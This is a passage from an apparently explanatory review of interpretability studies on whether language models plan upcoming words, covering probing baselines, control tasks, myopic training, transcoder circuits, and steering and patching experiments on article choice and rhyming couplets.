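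The hidden states predict the next event better than these baselines do, but this advantage may not reach very far in the text. The average gap between one event and the next was only 344 characters, or a few sentences. A baseline that used only the last three sentences did better than both main baselines in three of the four models, reducing OLMo's advantage from .090 to .079, though the hidden states still predicted better. A language model fine-tuned on the training stories would be a harder test, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that stronger text predictors remain to be tried.

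They also tested whether they could use the readable information to change the stories. In OLMo, they took the direction the probe used to predict that the next event would be social, meaning a change between characters, and added it to the hidden state at the last prompt token and at every later step. At a strength of 16 times the normal variation along this direction, adding it raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. At double the strength, the share rose by 26.1 points and fell by 32.7, but seven of the 100 stories with the direction added no longer contained any events. A random direction reduced the share by 6.6 points at the lower strength and 7.8 at the higher.

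In a smaller pilot with Gemma, steering failed to control the share of social events. At moderate strength, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced the share, and at the two highest strengths every steered story broke down. Yet of the four models, Gemma's next events were the easiest to decode, so ease of decoding was a poor guide to whether steering would work.

Even the success in OLMo is weak evidence of planning, because the steering continued throughout the story. A vector that makes the model write more about relationships at each moment would produce more social events without lookahead. The steering also changed the other labels. To test whether OLMo prepares the next event in advance, one would have to change the hidden state only at the end of the current event and see what follows.

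### When the probe learns the task

A text-only baseline doesn't reveal whether a probe is memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a separate control for this. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe to predict these labels. The model had no reason to represent them, so a high score suggests that the probe has learned them by itself. The measure is

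selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe on the counting model can read two places ahead by learning that "4" goes with "8" and "6" with "10". If each number gets a random label instead, the probe can learn those pairs just as easily, so its selectivity is close to zero. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain a forecast, although they may still contain one.

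In experiments on part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes with extra layers but more selective. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, although it may miss information that the hidden states encode nonlinearly.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table can solve a control task without learning any weights. It returns the stored label for each familiar word and the most common label for any new word. Real language is harder to label because the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Accuracy on the two tasks may therefore differ partly because one is harder.

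*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives evidence that a control score depends on the language model as well as the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The probe evidently relied on how clearly the trained model's hidden states identified each word, so low selectivity can come from clear hidden states as well as from an overpowered probe.

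A control task also can't replace a text-only baseline. A probe that links "financial records" to "accountant" has learned a real pattern in English, which the control task's random labels lack. The probe could therefore be highly selective and still show only that the occupation is predictable from the prompt.

### Answers that follow by elimination

Sometimes the design of an experiment reveals the answer. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about the path a model does not take. Each prompt described a small graph with two starting actions, A and B, whose paths led to different rewards. Gemma-4-31B-it had to reply with the better action. A probe used the hidden state just before the reply to identify a point along the path not chosen.

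The probe's target was originally the end of the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot graphs, that point also had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a simple text search could find it. Sion noticed this before recording any hidden states and changed the target to the second point along the path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

The main test used pairs of graphs, and the probe had to be right on both graphs in a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from independent guesses and 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text plus the model's own choice. This failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe's method was unreliable. It compared the hidden state with fixed vectors for the candidates' labels, and follow-up work found that this couldn't reliably identify even points named in the prompt.

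Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with hidden states recorded where the labels appeared in the prompt. On the development graphs, the new probe was right on both members of a pair 68.8% of the time. It could have achieved this even if Gemma doesn't represent the path it rejects, because there were only two second points, one on each path. A probe that can recognise the one on the chosen path can identify the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 81.8%.

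The repaired design used matched pairs of graphs. Sion gave the unchosen path a fork, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to an equally long dead end, then swapped the two branches' roles in the second graph. The model's choice and the candidates' labels stayed the same, and the hidden states recorded for the candidates were bit-for-bit identical. A predictor that uses only this information must give the same answer for both graphs, so any predictor that is right more than half the time must also use information about how the graphs differ.

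On these pairs the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18). To check that the probe could have detected a signal, Sion tested it on two easier targets. It identified the first point on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the path's continuation 75.6% of the time. In an earlier round it had scored only 39.9% on the first point, and Sion had treated the negative result as inconclusive.

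These checks make the later negative result more informative, but that result comes from only one type of probe on one model. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of graphs would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and did not run the test. When the prompt listed the changed rules before the candidate labels, so that the candidates' hidden states could differ between the two graphs, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The order of the prompt therefore strongly affects what a probe can detect.

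Matched pairs also need the right chance level. Sion originally required both predictions in a pair to be correct and took chance to be 25%, which is right if the predictions are independent. But a probe with no information about the correct answers could still always give opposite answers for the two graphs. It would then have a 50% chance of getting both right, because the correct answers are also opposite. In a simulation of this case, the original rule found an effect every time, although there was none. Sion corrected the rule before recording the new hidden states, by scoring each graph against 50% and treating related graphs as a single unit.

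### Information stored for later and information left behind

Information about later text in a hidden state may be just a by-product of predicting the next token. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine try to separate pre-caching, which is storing information for later use, from breadcrumbs, which are features that a model computes for the current prediction and that happen to help with later ones too.

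Their test changes how the model learns. If E(j) is the prediction error at position j and θ(i) stands for the model's weights as used at position i, the training signal is

Σ ∂E(j)/∂θ(i), summed over all i ≤ j.

The terms with i < j carry later errors back to earlier positions and so encourage pre-caching. Myopic training omits these terms. The model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training doesn't optimize those states to help later predictions. The difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

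The first experiment used a task where pre-caching should help a lot. Each position n has a random number x(n). With probability p, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, and otherwise it is x(n). Computing sin(10x(n)) at position n doesn't help produce the output there, but it may save work at later positions. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it.

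Small two-layer models with ordinary training computed the target anyway, and a linear probe could read it from the first layer. The probe could not have computed the target from x(n) alone, because the two have almost no linear correlation. Few natural targets allow this check. With ordinary training, the models' error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. With myopic training, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero.

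Results on natural text were very different. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model solely to predict the next token while reading the ordinary model's hidden states. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so training for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

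Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. However, the Pythia models had ordinary training before their myopic training, and all the natural-text models trained on sequences of just 64 tokens. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much information far larger models store for use hundreds of tokens later.

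The myopia gap also doesn't measure planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because a model could have a gap of zero and still plan its next noun. Myopic training would still reward a representation of "accountant" that helps the model choose "an". Wu and colleagues would count that representation as a breadcrumb, but it could also meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

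## Testing one-word lookahead with "a" and "an"

A model needs some information about the coming word to write "an" before "accountant". It may not need any to write "a", because "a" is by far the more common article and a model that always writes it will usually be right.

Some models do default to "a". In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Miller and Neo struggled to find any prompt that made GPT-2 Large prefer "an". In a text collection where "an" occurred 12,000 times, it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. They eventually used a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, and changed "apple" to "lemon" to get "a". Patching one neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the model's preference for "an". This neuron directly raises the score of "an", so it acts near the end of the model's computation. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in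 Transformers* (2024), Neo, Cohen and Barez found attention heads that activate such neurons in particular contexts. Neither study shows whether the model represents the coming noun.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

To look for the noun, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. In each layer, the part that works on one position at a time is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its neurons can be hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP, with many more units, of which only a few are active at once. It computes

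z = f(W h + b)

m = V z + c,

where h is the MLP's input and m is an estimate of its output. W, V, b and c are learned, and in the Qwen3 transcoders f sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes m towards the MLP's real output while keeping most of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and these transcoders have 163,840 per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises most.

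A feature circuit is a graph of how the active features affect each other and the output on one prompt. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, and has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's errors so that the output on this prompt stays exactly the same.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the hidden states. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.
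3. Calculate those contributions. For a feature s that acts on a later feature t at the same position, without passing through attention, the direct effect is z(s) × (v(s) · w(t)). Here v(s) is the vector that s adds to the residual stream, and w(t) is the vector that t responds to.
4. Remove the least influential features and connections, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

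For the accountant prompt, the circuit in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model runs from features for accounting, through features that raise "accountant", to features that raise "an". Because of the freezing in step 2, the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

There is also some doubt about whether transcoder features are real parts of the model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, reported that recovering most of a model's performance on a "greater-than" task took only a handful of transcoder features but many more neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 open transcoders are near copies of single neurons, and that the others match the MLP's computation poorly. When they trained two transcoders with a million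 features each on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. They also call the transcoders they tested for Qwen3 4B weak. A feature labelled "accountant" is therefore only a candidate for a real part of the model until an intervention shows that it affects the output.

### Removing and amplifying the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts describing occupations and objects, 353 that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an". Each prompt begins with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to show the model the format. A model that always answered "a" would be right on 77% of the prompts, so they report recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of the "an" prompts on which the model's top prediction is "an".

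All the Qwen3 models had recall above 80% for "a". For "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had zero recall because they always predicted "a". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion.

The researchers then automatically selected planning features that were active at the word "is" and either raised the score of the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. On prompts that needed "an", removing the features lowered the probability of "an", and amplifying them raised it sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on the "a" prompts.

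The model may represent the upcoming noun even if losing that representation has no effect on "a". A model that was going to write "a therapist" and loses its representation of "therapist" can default to "a", the more common article, and still be right, but the same default is wrong if it was going to write "an accountant" and loses "accountant". Only the "an" prompts can therefore show that the choice of article depends on the noun.

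Choosing prompts by success also risks misleading results. Almost any disturbance could lower the right article's probability where the model already strongly favours it, or raise it where the model favours the wrong one. As a baseline, Hanna and Ameisen changed equal numbers of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Zeroing these features occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help, so the amplification result differs more clearly from the baseline than the removal result does. However, the removal result is more relevant to what the model normally does, because amplification pushes features to five times their usual strength.

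The researchers also tested whether amplifying "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, without an intermediate step that works out which article fits. This could happen if the vectors for the two words were similar. They changed the planning features while freezing all the others. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that raise "an".

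There is a partial explanation for why the mid-sized models often fail. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, so its remaining errors probably arise later in the circuit.

The result only partly carries over to other languages. On a similar Spanish task with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese has measure words, which go between a number and a noun and depend on the noun, a bit like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between pairs of prompts produced the other prompt's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52.2% in the best. This test used only ten prompts.

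### From the next word's sound to the article

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee studied how information about the next word could determine the choice between "a" and "an". They used the chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B, and began with token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

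Researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling and sound agree, like "apple" and "banana". On exceptions like "hour" and "university", it got all 41 right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance, so the distinction seems to lie along a single direction.

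Kim and Lee interpret this direction as the sound of the word, but it could equally represent "takes an", because they labeled each word by the article it nearly always follows in Wikipedia. Another of their results fits the second reading. When they asked the models directly whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, moving the word along the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answer.

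The invented words came from a version of the wug test, in which psychologists ask people to inflect made-up words. For each model, Kim and Lee generated 500 embeddings that resembled those of real words and varied only their position along the sound direction. They put each one into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the model translate it into English. The models used "a" for almost all the invented words at the consonant end and "an" for most of those at the vowel end. They had never seen these words, so they can't have memorised the articles. However, the invented word was already in the prompt, so the test shows that the models can use a word's sound but doesn't show whether they can anticipate the word.

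The test of anticipation used ordinary Wikipedia text and the Future Lens probe mentioned earlier, which can usually read the word after the article from the hidden state just before it. Kim and Lee then ran the probe's matrix W in reverse, to find the direction in that hidden state that corresponds to the sound direction d in the forecast:

s = Wᵀd / |Wᵀd|.

They had trained W under a constraint that makes its transpose, Wᵀ, undo it. Next, they set the hidden state's component along s to its average value for the opposite article. At the best layer for each model, this change flipped the preferred article in roughly 84 to 90% of cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, it flipped 92.5% of "an" choices and 79.7% of "a" choices. In similar experiments, the intervention flipped 74.9% of choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in a French model, and 66.3% of choices between "un" and "uno" in an Italian one.

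Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters do well here, yet Qwen3 models of similar size never wrote "an". The difference is probably in the examples. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top guess was right for both the article and the word after it, so their results cover only cases where the model succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often models succeed.

The flips are also weaker evidence of planning than their size suggests. They occurred mainly in the last layers, where the hidden state is about to be converted into output scores. The direction s might partly overlap with whatever raises "an" over "a" at that point. If so, the intervention would change the article directly, not through a forecast of the noun. Freezing the later computation, as in the Qwen3 experiments, would help separate the two explanations.

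### Changing the answer before the model starts it

Both sets of experiments intervene immediately before the article. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, within the question. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions written to elicit one of 20 nouns, half of which start with a vowel. For a pair such as "eye" and "heart", they computed a steering vector from the hidden states on questions about each noun, then added it at a single position near the end of a new question.

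In every model, steering made the target noun more frequent in the answers and shifted the balance of "a" and "an" towards the article that fits that noun. Steering from "eye" towards "heart", for example, produced more "a" and less "an". Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question. It worked best at the question mark for the Llama and Qwen models on questions that suited both nouns, and for the chat version of Qwen3 14B on questions that pointed to one noun.

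On questions that pointed to one noun, steered models gave the target noun much less often than when asked about it normally. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan is spread over several positions and layers. Their article measure is also rather loose, because it counts "a" or "an" anywhere in the answer, even before a word other than the target noun.

Using this result to measure a horizon has a more basic problem. A vector computed from questions about hearts and questions about eyes may change the model's representation of the question's topic. The model could then select "heart" only when it reaches the article and still give the same answers. The experiment shows that information at the end of the question affects both the article and the noun, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen the noun by then.

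### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

Perhaps the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase. It would then write "an" as the first part of that phrase, much as it can write "New" as the first part of "New York", without having to work out the article from the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen answer this with prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should continue with "is 1". The number depends on a subtraction, so the model is much less likely to be reciting a stored phrase. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters always wrote "is" when the answer was 1, while the smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The smaller models could do the arithmetic, since they still gave the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". In the circuits, features for "1" activated features that raise the probability of "is". Removing them made "is" less likely,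 and amplifying them made it more likely.

A model could still use a shortcut, learning that "is" follows when the two numbers in the prompt differ by one, without representing the answer. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3 27B with questions whose answers were 1 or 3, steering at the question mark. On questions whose answer was 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. For one question about lost keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone can't explain the changed answer.

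In the other direction, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases, but the number never became 3. So the evidence that the model represents the answer comes from a few successes in one direction. Each answer had only ten test questions, and if the question about keys was one of them, it could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

Even a convincing result on "is 1" would not rule out stored phrases in the article task, because a model may handle the two tasks differently. The invented words count against the idea that models use a stored phrase for every noun, since no such phrase could exist for them. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40% of cases. This also counts against the idea, because it shows that models can write the noun without its usual article.

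In the larger models, the verb can also change the number. Qwen3 14B and 32B almost always gave the correct number after the correct verb, but when the researchers supplied "is" where the answer called for "are", these models often wrote "1" to match. So the representation of the number can influence the verb even if the number is not yet fixed.

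## Testing longer lookahead with rhyming couplets

The article tests measure lookahead of only one or two tokens. Rhyming couplets allow a longer test, because the last word of the first line restricts the last word of the second long before the model writes it. In the couplets that Ma and Rui collected for *Where's the Plan?*, the second rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The model still has a choice, because many words rhyme with a word like "fright". Researchers can score the results automatically with a pronouncing dictionary.

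A correct rhyme alone doesn't show that a model planned it. The model might write most of the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word, which Lindsey and colleagues call improvisation. Improvising can fail because the words already written may leave no rhyme that makes sense. A model that plans would first choose an ending, or at least its sound, and then write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

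### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analyzed the model with a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder variant in which one feature can contribute to the output of several layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

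Suppressing the "rabbit" features gave the line "His hunger was a powerful habit". The changed ending is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the line also changed, from "like a starving", which prepares for an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit. This second change is what we would expect if the model also planned backward from the ending.

They also tested where the intervention had to happen by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green", found in another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the hidden state at the line break can evidently control the word itself and not just its sound. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

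The 70% measures how well the model follows a word that researchers have inserted. How often the model picks an ending on its own is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey's team also gave no numerical steering strength. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment.

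### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues looked for a simpler test that would work on many open models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. To move a model from family A to family B, the vector is

s = 1.5 × (average h for lines ending in B − average h for lines ending in A),

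where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. They added s at that single token while the model read a new line from family A, then let it write the second line without further interference. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best.

Steering worked in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

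To test for backward planning, they measured whether the words before the rhyme suit it. They took a finished second line, deleted its last word and the entire first line, and had the model fill in the last word again. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If it had chosen the earlier words to suit that rhyme, it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", or another word in the same rhyme family, more often than chance. They estimated chance as the average rate at which words from the other families appeared. Every model produced words from the original family more often than that, and the models recovered the new rhyme from steered lines nearly as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines.

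This is good evidence that the middle of the line carries some information about the ending, but part of the effect could come from the topic. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or brightness, so the steering vector may encode topic as well as sound. A second line about darkness would then be more likely to end in "night" even if the model had not planned the rhyme.

The regeneration test also doesn't show when the preparation began. A model that starts preparing for "trick" only two words before the end of the line would pass it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads. In four couplets, setting only these heads' outputs to their values under steering recovered 59 to 93% of the shift in preferred wording. The heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they usually affect word choice only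 towards the end of the second line. Active preparation in this model therefore seems to cover a few words rather than the whole line.

Steering was much less effective for particular words than for rhyme sounds. Steering between the rhyming words "night" and "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This may be partly because the vectors came from only a handful of prompts. Still, these experiments mostly controlled a sound, whereas the Haiku experiments controlled a word.

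### Patching the end of the first line

Ma and Rui used probes and then activation patching on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they had the largest model in each family continue 1,200 passages of general text, and trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances ahead. The probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a baseline based only on token frequency.

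In couplets, a probe on the line break predicted the coming rhyme word far better than the eight-token probe did on general text, although the distance was about the same. In the largest models, it also did better than a probe on the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. This advantage grew with size in Gemma-3, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

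The control shows that the probes don't succeed at this distance on just any text, but it can't show that the model has chosen a rhyme, because couplets are also easier for a reader to predict. Someone who has seen only "fright" could often guess "night" correctly, and the study had no text-only baseline to measure how often. Ma and Rui acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that the line break may simply pick up information about the rhyme word through attention, without any later step using it.

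Patching tests whether later steps use the rhyme information in a hidden state. The researchers used five pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Each prompt also included the start of the second line, "and hoped that". While the model processed the "fright" version, the researchers replaced the hidden state at one position and one layer with the corresponding state from the "fear" version, then sampled 20 completions. A completion counted as a success if it rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

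In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but much less from around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and its success rate reached 63% at layer 33. The later layers were evidently getting the rhyme from the line break instead of from the last word. The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs. Its 95% interval is 48 to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%.

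No other model showed this shift. The table gives the percentage of completions that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers of a position at once.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

A probe could read rhyme information at the line break in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but replacing that information had almost no effect on the rhyme. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B lacks a mechanism that the smaller Gemma-3-27B has. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

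They did find how the information gets to the line break in that model. They ranked attention heads by how strongly they look from the line break to the last word, and then tested the top ones with a method called path patching:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with the last word's hidden state replaced by the one for "fear", and record what the selected heads send to the line break.
2. Run the "fright" prompt again without that replacement, and insert only the recorded outputs at the line break.

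Patching five attention heads from layers 28 and 30 made 57% of completions take the new rhyme, about nine tenths of the 63% from replacing the whole hidden state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the line break, so the sound of the last word must reach the line break mainly through a few attention heads that copy it there. The nine tenths is a rough estimate because there were so few prompts.

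### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on rhyming couplets. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

The model's circuits show little sign of the rhyme early in the second line. Around the middle of the line, features that indicate the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They make the model look back to the end of the first line and carry forward features for its sound, which eventually produce the rhyme. Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen switched on the line-ending features near the start of the line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two tokens early. When they suppressed these features,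 the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before.

To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Steering these models also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did.

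The test for backward planning was whether the changed words made the new rhyme easier to reach. The model was given the original second line and the one it had written under steering, each without its last word, and completed both while being steered towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so there was little evidence of backward planning.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, whose regeneration test found backward planning in every model, including those from the Qwen3 family, but the two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could get the rhyme only from the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model still had a strong signal about which sound to use, and a slightly better lead-up may have added little. Their test could therefore miss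 weak backward planning that a regeneration test would detect. However, a shared topic could look like planning in the regeneration test.

In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word before it wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". To see whether such features can shape a phrase, Hanna and Ameisen amplified them while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When they amplified the "night" feature, it became "She saw a cat in the night".

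The researchers counted a success only if the output contained the target word, made sense up to that point and adapted its wording to fit the target. The best model met all three criteria in only 10% of cases. The successes also covered very short distances, since "in the" is just two words. This is some evidence of backward planning, but only for a stock phrase, and only after the researchers had put the target word into the model's hidden state.

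### Small models that improvise

Nainani and colleagues tried to turn the search for planned tokens into a partly automatic procedure that doesn't require guessing the distance. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down a single set of activations instead of imitating a computation. Checking every feature at every layer and position would take about 42 million tests for a 100-token prompt, so the procedure narrows them down:

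1. Find a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token.
2. Keep the features that also raise the score of a token the model writes later, and group those that point to the same token.
3. Suppress each group and regenerate the text. The group counts as planning if the later token disappears and the text leading up to it changes, as their definition requires.
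4. Work backwards to find the earliest position where the group still has this effect.

If features for the later token matter only immediately before the model writes it, the procedure classifies the case as improvisation. It leaves the case unclassified if the token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the features produces nonsense.

The chat version of Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The procedure found no planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues about sound combined with features for compulsion, presumably from "had to". Although this is only one poem, it shows that a model can produce a good rhyme by improvising.

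On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. In one task, the program had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. When the model was predicting the comma after the list's name, it already had active features for the "1" that selects the second item, which appears eight tokens later. Suppressing those features made the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

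That example also shows a weakness in the third step. A closing bracket ends the sorting instruction, which leaves no place for the "1". The features might therefore have been promoting only the comma, not the "1". To test this, one could suppress the features, force the model to write the comma anyway, and see whether "1" still follows.

Another example can't show planning. For a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt names the kind of number, and information in these models flows only forwards, so the hidden state at "find" can't contain a plan for that formula. Suppressing a feature there may change the program for some other reason.

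Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for the line-break effect seen in Haiku. A few months earlier, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reported that the sharp peak in steering's effect replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The newer study shows that the peak in these models falls on the last token before the rhyme word, where steering can directly influence the next word. Random features usually had their largest effect there too, although it was far smaller. A peak there is therefore expected and isn't evidence of planning. The peak in Haiku was several words earlier, so it needs another explanation.

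In a stricter test, Jacopin steered at the line break and had the models write the whole next line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme did not change to match it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" and keeps the poem's original rhyme. The steering vector was strong enough to change the output, but it affected only the first word.

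A transcoder might fail to capture the relevant features, so Jacopin also used patching in Gemma 2 2B. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which the fourth line was supposed to rhyme with. Replacing the hidden state at one poem's line break with the other poem's, at every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The hidden states at the two line breaks differed, so they carried some trace of the last word, but it had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

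### A plan or a cue to reread

The results of Maar and colleagues largely agree with those of Ma and Rui, though their conclusions differ. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal from 1 billion parameters upwards, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in only one of the 14 models they tested. In both studies, interventions at the last word of the first line change the rhyme in nearly every model, and interventions at the line break work in Gemma-3-27B but have hardly any effect in Qwen3 or Llama-3. Maar and colleagues also find a clear line-break effect in Gemma2 9B, from a family that Ma and Rui did not test.

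The disagreement is mostly about what to call the effect at the last word. Maar and colleagues treat it as control over a plan. Ma and Rui describe the same pattern as the model continuing to rely on the rhyme word, and reserve the term "planning site" for the line break. But their formal definition of a planning site is any position where swapping the hidden state substantially redirects the rhyme, which would include the last word in most of their models.

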